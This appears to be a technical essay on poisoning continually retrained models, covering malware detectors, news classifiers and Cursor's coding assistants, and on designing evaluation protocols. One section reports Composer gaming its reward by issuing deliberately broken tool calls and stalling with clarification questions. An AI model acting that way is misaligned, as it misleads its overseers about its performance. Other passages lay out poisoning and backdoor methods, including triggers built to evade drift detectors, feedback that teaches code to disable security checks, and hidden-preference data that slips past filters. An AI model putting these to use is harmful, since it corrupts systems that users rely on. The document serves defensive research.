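Although the single model with a 24-month window and the 24 voting models have the same exposure, the poison can influence everything the single model does but controls at most three of the voting models at a time.

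A release can contain poisoned documents without the attack succeeding. Suppose an attacker plants 100 documents a month from March to May, and a backdoor needs 250 to work. With a six-month window, the eight monthly releases from March to October contain 100, 200, 300, 300, 300, 300, 200 and 100 planted documents, so the backdoor works in the four from May to August. With a one-month window, no release contains more than 100, so the backdoor never works. If the operator keeps all past data, every release from May onwards contains 300.

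With 24 one-month models, no voter gets enough poison to learn the backdoor. If each model trains on three months instead, the poison reaches five models, but only May's gets all 300 poisoned documents. The threshold of 250 documents is only an example. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, it was somewhere between 100 and 250 for one kind of backdoor in language models trained from scratch, and a headline classifier might need far fewer or far more.

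The formulas count releases, not time. If July's update fails its checks, June's release and any backdoor in it stay in service for another month. The formulas also assume that poisoned releases don't influence the honest data collected later.

The formulas for a window and for temporal aggregation don't apply when the operator starts each update from the previous model's parameters, because the effect of the poisoning can then outlast the planted examples. To find out when the effect ends, the operator would have to keep testing the model through many clean updates.

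## 2026: malware detectors and coding assistants that update in use

Wang and Feizi's monthly test adds every HuffPost headline to the training data with its published label and replaces the model at the end of each month. Malware detectors and coding assistants differ from this process at almost every step.

| | Monthly news test | Malware detector | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an update | The end of the month | The end of the month, or an alarm that the data has changed | The end of the previous update, a few hours earlier |
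| What enters training | Every headline | The few programs that analysts have time to label | Users' sessions with the current release |
| Where the labels come from | HuffPost | Analysts | Users' reactions |
| How the current release affects the next training set | It doesn't | It helps choose which programs analysts see | It writes the code that users react to |
| Check before release | None | None in the tests described below | Automatic test suites |

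### Fifty labels a month

Malware classifiers go out of date quickly. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained one on a year of Android apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Retraining requires new labels, and an expert may have to examine each app, so an operator can label only a small share of new apps.

The usual answer is active learning. Each month, analysts label the new apps the classifier is least sure about, and the operator retrains it with the new labels. Chen and colleagues tried 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels a month on apps from 2013 to 2018, scoring each model on the following month's apps. With 200 labels a month, their method missed 9% of malware, compared with 14% for the best earlier method.

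The choice of apps to label can matter a great deal. In June 2014, both methods missed every sample of a ransomware family called Mecor. The new method picked some Mecor samples for labelling, and its F1 score recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 the next month. The older method picked none, and its score stayed low for the rest of the year.

An attacker could exploit this. Suppose 4,000 apps arrive in a month, analysts can label 50, and an attacker submits 50 strange but harmless apps. If the classifier is less sure about those 50 than about any other app, the analysts will label only those and never get to that month's equivalent of Mecor. The attacker would have supplied about 1% of the month's apps but all of its new training data, so a guarantee that assumes the attacker controls at most 1% of the training stream would no longer apply.

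Those 50 apps would still be a tiny part of a training set that began with 30,000. But Chen and colleagues continue training from the previous month's model, partly because this makes the model learn more from the newest apps. That helps it keep up with new malware, but it would presumably also make poisoned apps more effective.

Chen and colleagues describe defending active learning against poisoning as an open problem. A clean-label attack could work even if the analysts labelled every sample correctly. Retraining without analysts may be worse. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier detector, DroidEvolver, that retrained on its own predictions, and later researchers found that it quickly poisoned itself.

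### A backdoor that has to get past two models

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a system with a classifier and a separate drift detector, which looks for programs unlike the training data. In most of their experiments, analysts inspect the 500 programs the detector ranks as most unusual. Malware gets through only if the classifier calls it harmless and the detector leaves it out of those 500.

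The experiments used Windows programs from the Bodmas dataset and Android apps from AndroZoo. The attacker knows 10% of the original training data and trains stand-in models on it, then uses them to design a trigger, a set of changes to a program's features that makes malware look harmless. The attacker adds the trigger to harmless programs and submits them for training, correctly labelled. After the operator retrains both models, the attacker adds the same trigger to malware.

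The trigger must therefore look unusual at first, so that the detector selects the harmless programs for training. After retraining, the trigger must look ordinary, so that the detector ignores the malware.

More poison generally helped the attacker slightly or made no difference against the classifier alone, but it sometimes lowered the success rate against both models together. This happens because of how CADE, one of the detectors, works. CADE compresses each program's features into a short list of numbers and is trained to reconstruct the features from that list. It is also trained to keep harmless programs close together, and it treats a program far from the centre of every known class as unusual. When many poisoned programs crowd around the harmless centre, CADE can't tell them apart well enough to reconstruct them, so it learns to place programs with the trigger further out, which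 makes malware carrying the trigger look unusual.

In one test on Windows programs, raising the number of poisoned programs from 100 to 1,000 roughly doubled the average distance from the centre of the harmless class, from 1.15 to 2.33. The attack's success rate against the classifier alone rose from 87% to 91%. The distance didn't grow steadily in a larger version of CADE tested on the same data, so an operator can't rely on this effect for protection.

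Without any poison, the same kind of trigger fooled the Windows classifier 96% of the time, so poisoning apparently contributed nothing to the 91%. Poisoning did help with a fainter trigger on Android apps, where success rose from about 72% without poison to about 87% with 4,000 poisoned apps.

Yang and colleagues retrained only once, and every program they added to the training set was poisoned. This isolates the effect of the poison, but it leaves out how poisoned programs compete with honest ones for analysts' time. Their results don't show how many poisoned programs would be selected if thousands of honest ones arrived in the same month, or what would happen over a year of retraining.

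### Retraining only when the data changes

An operator can save work by retraining only when an alarm detects distribution shift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compares this with never retraining and with retraining on every new batch. The experiments used 23,190 Android malware samples from five families, in date order and batches of 50. The table gives average results for a small neural network.

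| When the model retrains | Accuracy | Retrainings saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| Every batch | 96.7% | None |
| When the share of outliers changes | 94.9% | About 65% |
| When the data clusters differently | 94.8% | About 58% |
| When a statistical test finds a difference from the last batch | 93.8% | About 69% |

An alarm therefore kept most of the benefit with less than half the retraining. The accuracies are probably higher than a real detector would achieve, though. The task was to tell two malware families apart, not to tell malware from harmless apps. Each retrained model learned from 30 samples in a batch and was first tested on the other 20, so it had already seen malware from that period. The researchers also chose each model's settings using the test samples, and they describe the results as an upper limit.

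The study did not include an attacker, but one could take advantage of the alarm. The statistical test compares each batch only with the previous one, so a boiling frog attack, which shifts the data gradually, might never trigger the alarm. An attacker who wanted faster results might trigger it deliberately with a burst of unusual files, so that the operator retrains just after the poison arrives.

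Batches of 50 samples also don't cover a fixed length of time. One malware family, Agent, took 12 years to fill 56 batches, or almost three months per batch, but an attacker could fill a batch in an afternoon by uploading 50 files. A guarantee against three poisoned batches would then cover only 150 uploads, which the attacker could make without waiting months for each batch to fill.

The dates are also doubtful. Berruz Chungata and colleagues ordered the samples by the date each app was last modified, which the app's author can set. The earliest sample of one family is dated January 2005, more than three years before the first Android phone went on sale. Chen and colleagues ordered most of their apps by when they first appeared on VirusTotal, which is much harder to backdate.

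### Altered apps and poisoned training data

Several recent studies of malware detectors combine an attacker with the passage of time, but the attacker changes the apps that the detector has to classify and leaves the training data alone. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) is the most useful of these for its three deployment protocols, which it applies to Android apps from 2008 to 2020:

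- **Same-year:** train on one year's apps and test on other apps from that year.
- **Cross-year:** train on one year and test on later years without updating the model.
- **Expanding-window:** retrain on all the data so far and test on later apps.

The researchers also added two controls. One trained on a sample of all past data no larger than a single year's training set, to separate the benefit of a longer history from that of more data. The other trained on the latest three years. In each test, the attacker changed a few features of each app, using a simple stand-in model to help choose them. The table shows accuracy for detectors that used the permissions and other features declared by apps run on real phones.

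| Training data | Unaltered apps | Altered apps |
|---|---|---|
| One year, no updates | 86.1% | 59.6% |
| All past data | 87.4% | 61.5% |
| Small sample of all past data | 86.5% | 64.2% |
| Latest three years | 86.0% | 53.0% |

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* concludes that retraining reduces the loss of robustness without removing it. This broadly holds for these features, but not for detectors that counted the system calls an app makes while running. On real phones, those detectors' accuracy on altered apps was 77.3% without updates and 66.6% when retrained on all past data. The attack also changed lists of features without building working apps, so some of the altered apps might not run.

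None of these figures measures poisoning. *REPLICANT* (2026) and *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) likewise test altered inputs, against detectors designed to adapt to change. However, the two kinds of attack can overlap in a system that retrains, because an altered app that analysts label in May becomes training data for June's release.

Attackers also respond to each release. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit drafts to public scanners such as VirusTotal and revise their code until nothing detects it. Replaying old data can't reproduce this, because the malware in it was adapted to the detectors that existed at the time and doesn't change in response to the defence being tested.

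### A coding assistant that learns from its users

Cursor's coding tools depend even more on how people respond to the current release. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how Cursor trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and its training data records which suggestions users accept.

In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

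0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Training therefore pushes Tab to show suggestions that users would accept more than 25% of the time. The method requires users' reactions to the current model's own suggestions, so Cursor has to deploy each new version before it can collect data for the next. When Jackson and colleagues wrote, deploying a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

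The example also gives a rough idea of what an attacker would need. Suppose honest users accept some insecure suggestion 10% of the time, so Tab should learn not to show it. If a share *s* of the people who see it are attackers who always accept, the acceptance rate is 0.1(1 − *s*) + *s*, which passes 25% when *s* is more than one in six. Attackers are unlikely to supply a sixth of Tab's total traffic, but a few accounts might supply a sixth of the traffic for a rarely used software library. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, and the company may filter suspicious accounts, so this is only an illustration.

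In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's parameters. The company then runs the new version on its test suites, including CursorBench, and deploys it if performance has not dropped significantly. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

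The company compared versions on live users and found that the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but they show that users' reactions measurably change the model, an effect an attacker would also rely on.

### Two rules that taught Composer the wrong thing

Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which Composer exploited its reward. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue a tool call in a valid format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

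In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward limited how often it asked, and the rate of edits would have kept falling sharply. The company noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

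Nobody attacked Composer in either case, but the first is a warning for anyone who defends a model by filtering its data. Even discarding malformed examples can do harm, because in a loop like this the model's own behaviour determines what the filter removes, and each release learns from what is left. In the monthly news test, a filter can remove good headlines, but the classifier can't learn to produce headlines that the filter will remove.

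### Has anyone poisoned a loop like this in a test?

No one appears to have published a measured poisoning test of a live retraining loop like Cursor's. The closest experiment, by Hillel and colleagues, tests poisoned user ratings. Their attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give either a true answer or a false one, then approves the false one whenever it appears. The attacker never writes the model's answer directly.

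They tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples of feedback, 10% of them poisoned. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model chose the false claim 51% of the time, up from 5%. When they asked it to write code, 60% of its solutions disabled a security check that confirms a website's identity. For false financial news, 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 clean ones raised the success rate on multiple-choice questions to 73%, from 34% without poison.

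The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer factual questions in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, the model still gave its original answers. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of its answers were false. These figures for facts therefore seem to understate the risk that an attack on code poses to a coding assistant.

But the experiment tuned the model in a single round on a fixed set of feedback. It had no later releases, no users reacting to the poisoned model, and no test suite that could block it. So it can't show whether honest users would reject the insecure code often enough to undo the attack, or accept the code without noticing and strengthen the attack. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves a limit on how much a few manipulated preferences can affect a different tuning method, but it doesn't measure an attack on a deployed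 service either.

### How long is a duration of three?

At one update every five hours, Composer could have 146 releases in a 730-hour month. An attack with a duration of 3 lasts three months in the news test, but would last 15 hours if each collection period were one Composer update. An attacker who watched every release could see the results and adjust the attack up to 146 times a month, compared with once in the news test.

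Switching from months to five-hour periods also weakens the protection from temporal aggregation. With 24 voting models, it can withstand at most 60 hours of poisoning instead of 12 months. To withstand a month, the operator would need at least 292 models.

Even 292 Composer releases wouldn't provide that guarantee. Each one starts from the previous release's parameters and learns from users' reactions to that release's work, so poison from one five-hour period could affect every later vote.

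## Designing a protocol: the choices and what each one measures

Anyone who simulates a series of releases has to decide how long each collection period lasts, for example a few hours or a month. The tester also faces about eight other choices, and a poor one can make a defence look stronger or weaker than it is.

Suppose a publisher collects 10,000 labelled headlines a month for 36 months. From month 13 on, it releases a new model every month, for a total of 24. It trains each model from scratch on the previous 12 months of headlines, then uses it to classify the current month's. One attacker plants 50 headlines in each of months 13, 14 and 15. Another plants all 150 in month 13. The table shows how many planted headlines are in each release's training data.

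| Release for month | 50 a month for three months | 150 in one month |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 50 | 150 |
| 15 | 100 | 150 |
| 16 to 25 | 150 | 150 |
| 26 | 100 | 0 |
| 27 | 50 | 0 |
| 28 to 36 | 0 | 0 |

The planted headlines peak at 150 out of 120,000, or 0.125% of the training data. The three-month attack reaches 14 releases, as the formula for a 12-month window predicts, and the one-month attack reaches 12. If the publisher kept all its data, the planted headlines would stay in the training data permanently, but by the end of month 36 they would make up only 0.042% of it.

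Under both schedules, each planted headline helps train 12 releases. Which schedule does more harm depends on how many headlines the attack needs. If 40 are enough, the three-month attack works in 14 releases and the one-month attack in 12. If it needs 120, the three-month attack works in 10 and the one-month attack in 12. The one-month attack may be easier to notice, since it supplies 1.5% of a month's headlines, compared with 0.5% for the three-month attack.

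### The unit of time

A short time unit can reveal sudden damage, but it leaves fewer examples for each test. If a classifier gets 90% of headlines right, the standard error of its measured accuracy (the typical size of the random error) is 0.3 percentage points for a month of 10,000 headlines and 1.6 points for a day of 333. A real one-point drop would be hard to see in the daily figures. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) found that a well-known set of 259,230 Android apps had only 75 from one month. Leaving that month out raised one detector's average score from 0.46 to 0.49.

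Measuring attack duration in a unit longer than the update cycle hides differences between attacks. If the operator updates monthly but the tester counts in years, a two-week attack and an 11-month attack can both have a duration of 1. The operator's update cycle is usually the best unit, as long as the tester also gives the results in days or hours.

### Whose dates to trust

An example's date may be when it was made, published, or first seen by a collector, and these can be years apart. *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) compared the compile date stored in each of 2.9 million Windows programs with the date someone first submitted the file to VirusTotal. The median gap was 203.5 days for harmless programs and 3,157 days, more than eight years, for malware. In the test data, only 22% of files had two dates within 30 days of each other.

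Some files had a compile date later than their arrival at VirusTotal. Malware authors falsify dates to mislead investigators, but harmless files have wrong dates too, for example because some developers replace the date with a fixed marker so that the same code always produces an identical file. Raff and Kapoor also trained models to work out the true order from the files' contents, but the best method put two files in the right order only 58% of the time.

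A tester who relied on compile dates would put many examples in the wrong month. An attacker could also upload 150 files in one afternoon with compile dates in 150 different months, and the formula would then give the attack a duration of more than 12 years.

A first-seen date is harder to fake, but it shows only that the file existed by then. It may also be a poor guide to when users could get the file. Chow and colleagues compared VirusTotal's dates with the upload dates of 430,000 apps on Google Play. For malware from 2023, VirusTotal's dates followed the store's timeline no better than random dates did.

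The right date to assign to an example depends on which operator the test imitates. For an app store, it is the day of upload, and for a company that gets its files from VirusTotal, it is the day of submission.

An archive with correct dates may still differ from the data the operator would have had at the time. Chow and colleagues sampled apps dated 2014 to 2018 from a collection as it stood in 2025, and again from the part of it that already existed in 2019. The mix of malware families differed because older malware was still being added to the collection after 2019.

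### Matching the operator's updates

The length of the training window can affect what a test measures even when overall accuracy hardly changes. Wang and Feizi trained their headline classifier without an attack, once on the latest month and once on the latest 12 months. Overall accuracy was 54.1% with one month and 53.2% with 12. But with the longer window, accuracy on World News fell from 59.0% to 25.6%, while accuracy on Travel rose from 52.3% to 62.3%. A study of attacks on World News that used the 12-month window would therefore start with a classifier that already got about three-quarters of those headlines wrong.

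The update method matters at least as much. In the invented test, the planted headlines are gone by the release for month 28 because the publisher trains every model from scratch. If the publisher instead continued training from the previous model's parameters, the damage might last longer. A fixed monthly schedule also wouldn't suit an operator who retrains only after an alarm.

The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes TemporalWiki, a benchmark that updates a language model on the differences between consecutive snapshots of the English Wikipedia. A false sentence that stays on a page for two years would be new in only one update, so the model would presumably train on it once. If the test retrained on whole snapshots instead, the sentence would be in every training set for those two years.

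### Labels that arrive late

Many tests give the operator every label immediately. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Botos, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which the model sees new images immediately but gets their labels a set number of steps later. On the largest dataset, with 39 million images, accuracy fell from 20.2% with no delay to 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps. A delay of ten steps caused about half of that loss. On school yearbook photos, a model with immediate labels recovered quickly after men's appearance changed in the 1970s, while models with moderate delays did worse and took longer to recover.

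If labels take an extra two months in the invented test, the three-month attack reaches the releases for months 16 to 29 instead of 14 to 27. Moderators get two more months to remove the planted headlines before training. But the publisher must also wait two more months to measure a release's accuracy, and by then two newer models have been deployed. A test without the delay would overstate how quickly the publisher could respond.

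Botos and colleagues reduced the loss by training on old labelled images that resemble the newest unlabelled ones. With a ten-step delay, this recovered all the lost accuracy on a dataset of landmarks. But an attacker might be able to make the model train again on images planted months ago by uploading similar unlabelled ones.

### The attack's start and schedule

An attack that starts too late in the data looks less persistent than it is. If the attacker plants headlines in months 30 to 32, they could affect the releases for months 31 to 44, but the invented history ends at month 36. The tester would see only six of the 14 affected releases and no recovery. With a three-month attack and a 12-month window, the latest start that leaves one clean release at the end is month 21. An attack that starts before month 13 leaves no earlier release to serve as a baseline.

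The tester should also include a schedule in which the poisoning increases slowly, such as 25 headlines, then 50, then 75. A defence that compares each month with the last may catch a sudden burst but miss a gradual increase, as the boiling frog experiments showed.

### What the attacker knows

Pawlak and colleagues compare attacks on continual learning by how much the attacker can see of the data stream and the model. Their attacker sees only one task's data, while Hu and Duan assume an attacker who knows the current model and the current batch.

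Testing against an attacker who knows everything about the system gives a useful worst case. But a publisher relying on that result alone might reject an inexpensive filter that stops nearly all attackers who can only post headlines. Testing only against an attacker who knows nothing about the system can make the publisher too confident in the filter. A sensible minimum is to test against two attackers, one who knows the publisher's categories and collection dates, and one who can also try out headlines on each released model before planting more.

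Testing against the attacker who tries out each release is slower, because the tester can't prepare the poisoned data in advance and has to train the 24 releases one after another.

### Limiting time and quantity together

If the tester limits only the number of planted headlines, 13 headlines spread over 13 months count as a smaller attack than 150 in one month. But if 24 models vote, each trained on a different month of data, the 13 headlines reach 13 models, which is a majority, and the 150 reach only one. If the tester limits only the duration, one planted headline counts the same as 10,000 in the same month.

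Wang and Feizi note that their vote limits the damage in both ways, provided each model learns from only a few periods. A tester could therefore report results for a grid of attacks, for instance ones lasting one, three and six months with 50, 150 and 500 planted headlines. The publisher could then look up the combination that seems realistic for its own site.

The poisoning rate also depends on whether the tester counts poison as a share of the month or of the whole training set. Pawlak and colleagues note that most standard defences assume only a small fraction of the data is poisoned. The 150 headlines planted in month 13 are 0.125% of a 12-month training set but 1.5% of that month, so the concentration is 12 times as high for a filter that examines each month separately.

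### Why a filter's catch rate is not enough

An operator can defend a model before, during or after training, but many tests cover only one of these stages. Testing only a filter can be especially misleading, as *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found with an attack that filters mostly failed to catch.

In one study, researchers had a language model give short answers to everyday prompts under hidden instructions to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers looked like ordinary training data for a concise assistant, such as "59°" for a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius. Even so, other models trained on these answers picked up the preference. GPT-4.1, for example, named the UK in about half its answers to questions about its favourites,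 while models trained on clean data almost never named the chosen subject.

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences on the data, counting a control that deleted a random tenth of it. In one of the strictest, a language model judged every example using a full description of the attack and its subject. The four main filters each caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples, although similar judges had caught every poisoned example from several earlier attacks.

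Rewriting every answer with another model helped more, but unevenly. In GPT-4.1 mini, the attack's success rate was 24% for Reagan, compared with 78% for the control. For the UK it was 52%, higher than the control's 36%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates the effect for Reagan but is a fair warning against relying on rewriting.

They also audited the finished models by asking them directly about their favourite things and having another model judge the replies. This audit flagged every evaluation of the poisoned models and 30% of those of a clean one. Petri, an automated auditor, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. Direct questions worked much less well on a backdoored version that favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan.

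A protocol should therefore score filters and audits separately and together. For a filter, the tester needs to measure the share of planted headlines removed, the share of honest headlines removed, and the attack success rate after training on the rest. For an audit, the tester needs to measure the share of compromised releases blocked and the share of clean releases blocked. In the invented test, ten releases contain no headlines from the three-month attack. An audit that blocked 30% of clean releases would block about three of these, and older models would stay in service.

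A check that blocks any unusually large change in the model could also block the release that would have ended an attack. Hu and Duan explain that a large change may mean that poison has just arrived, or that clean data is correcting an already damaged model.

These experiments don't directly show what a few planted headlines would do in a stream, because in the main tests all the training examples came from the biased model and there were no later releases. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples. At the same 40% share, a mix of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000.

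Souly and colleagues found that their backdoors depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents. If the invented publisher keeps all its data, the number of planted headlines stays at 150 while their share falls from a peak of 0.1% to 0.042%. An attack that depends on the number should persist, while one that depends on the share may fade. Reporting both the number and the share for every release would help a tester tell which kind of attack it is.

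### When to test and what to record

The tester should score each release on the current month's headlines before any later model trains on them. The test set should contain no planted headlines. To measure a backdoor, the tester adds the trigger to copies of the clean headlines.

Each month also needs its own score, because a running average can hide a sudden jump in attack success. *TESSERACT* also recommends monthly scores when each month has enough examples.

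| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of the month's honest headlines that the release classifies correctly |
| Attack success | Share of attacked or triggered headlines that get the attacker's category |
| Gap from a matched clean run | Difference in both figures from a model with the same history but no poison |
| First successful release | First month in which attack success reaches a threshold, such as 20% |
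| Compromised releases | Number of releases at or above the threshold |
| Time to recovery | Months from the last planted headline to the first release after which attack success stays below the threshold |

The tester should fix the threshold before seeing any results. Recovery should count only if it lasts, since one backdoor that Cui and colleagues tested faded after one round of training and partly returned after the next.

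In the matched clean run, honest headlines replace the planted ones, so the training set is the same size as in the attacked run. Both runs also use the same settings and random numbers. The release for month 13 trains only on data from before the attack, so the two runs should give identical results for that month. If they don't, the test has a mistake. The tester also needs a clean run with the defence switched off, because a defence may lower accuracy even when nobody attacks.

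A clean run separates the effect of poison from natural decline, but it doesn't show what causes the decline. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) divides an older model's accuracy by that of a model trained on data from the test period itself. For yearbook photos from around 1970, one model's accuracy dropped from 99% to 77%, but the ratio was about 90%. More of the drop therefore came from the photos being harder to classify than from the model being out of date.

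With all three models, a tester can divide the errors by cause. If the poisoned model gets 70% of headlines right, the matched clean model 78% and a model trained on the current month 80%, then poison accounts for eight percentage points of error and out-of-date training data for two. The other 20 points would be there without either.

### Two defences with the same average

These invented figures describe two defences against the same three-month attack, with equal accuracy on honest headlines.

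| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 12% in 14 releases, 0% in ten | 84% in two releases, 0% in 22 |
| Average over 24 releases | 7% | 7% |
| Worst release | 12% | 84% |
| First successful release (20% or more) | None | Month 20 |
| Compromised releases | 0 | 2 |
| Time to recovery | Not needed | 7 months |

If the attacker tries the same number of headlines every month, both defences let the same number through, so their averages give no reason to prefer either. But an attacker who tests each release can save the important headlines for months 20 and 21, when most of them will work against Defence B. Defence B is therefore much worse for a publisher worried about one damaging story.

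Real results can differ in the same way. In Iovine and colleagues' tests on yearbook photos, two methods averaged 92.8% and 92.6% on later years but scored 76.8% and 70.3% in their worst years. *TESSERACT* gives DREBIN and a deep-learning detector average scores of 0.50 and 0.49 over 48 months. The deep-learning detector led in the second year, 0.55 to 0.51, but trailed in the third, 0.35 to 0.39.

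### How many runs make a result

The results from the 24 monthly releases are correlated because the releases share training data. Consecutive releases have 11 of their 12 months in common, and at most two of the 24 can have entirely separate training data. Compromising 14 releases is therefore not the same as 14 separate successes, and a tester who treats the releases as 24 independent experiments will report far too little uncertainty.

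A better approach is to repeat the whole history with different start dates and random seeds. The seed determines the random numbers used in training and could also determine which headlines the attacker plants. Each run gives one result, such as the number of compromised releases, which the tester compares with the result of the matched clean run.

Start dates matter because a method can do well in one period by luck. Chow and colleagues trained malware detectors on each year from 2014 to 2017 and tested them on the following year. On one dataset, the detector MalScan scored 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and then 0.83. It beat DREBIN in the last test, where DREBIN scored 0.80, but over all four tests DREBIN averaged 0.72 and MalScan 0.56. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the average and the spread across start dates.

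The invented test could use start dates in months 13, 17 and 21, with the one-month and three-month attacks at each. These six schedules, with 24 releases and five seeds, require

24 × 6 × 5 = 720 trainings.

That covers one defence. The matched clean runs add only 120 more, because all six schedules can share them. At ten minutes each, the 720 trainings would take five days on one processor. That is manageable for a headline classifier, but the same number of trainings would not be manageable for a large language model. Botos and colleagues' study of label delay took about 25,000 GPU hours, or almost three years on a single GPU. Draganov and colleagues say the amount of computation required limited their significance tests.

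If the publisher trains each release from scratch on a 12-month window, the tester can skip almost half the training runs. Releases trained without planted headlines are the same as in the clean run, so the tester needs to train only 14 new models for each three-month attack and 12 for each one-month attack. Six schedules with five seeds each then take 390 training runs instead of 720. Fewer runs can be skipped if the publisher keeps all its data. If each model starts from the previous one's parameters, the tester must train a new model for every release after the attack begins.

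Testers can also reduce the number of runs by trying many schedules once and repeating only the most harmful. The repeats should use new seeds, because the schedule that looked worst in a single run may have done so partly by chance.

Extra seeds show how much the results vary with the randomness in training, but not how the defence would have done at another publisher or in another three years of news. Runs with different start dates also draw on the same 36 months, so a second archive may be more informative than another five seeds.

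### What replaying old data cannot show

In a replay, the tester inserts the attack, so the results don't measure how often attacks happen in practice. They can show that a defence prevents ten compromised releases and lowers accuracy by one percentage point, but whether it is worth using depends on how often the publisher is attacked. It probably is if attacks happen every year, but a publisher that is never attacked would lose accuracy and gain nothing.

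Replays also don't show whether a real attacker would wait two years between planted headlines. Unlike a simulated attacker, a real one would have to keep accounts open, pay people and still care about the target after that time. Testing a two-year attack shows what it could do, but the publisher needs other evidence to judge whether anyone would carry it out.

The honest data in an archive does not change in response to the simulated release. If a poisoned classifier started hiding political stories, readers might complain, contributors might change their headlines, and the publisher might go back to an older model, but the archive would contain none of these reactions. The problem is worse for a coding assistant, because its logs record reactions only to the suggestions that users saw. A different release would have made different suggestions, and nobody knows which ones users would have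 accepted. A tester can simulate users, but then the results depend on how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

An attack test also covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Before *Phantom Transfer*, a tester could have run the same kinds of filters against several older attacks, seen the filters catch every poisoned example, and concluded that they worked.
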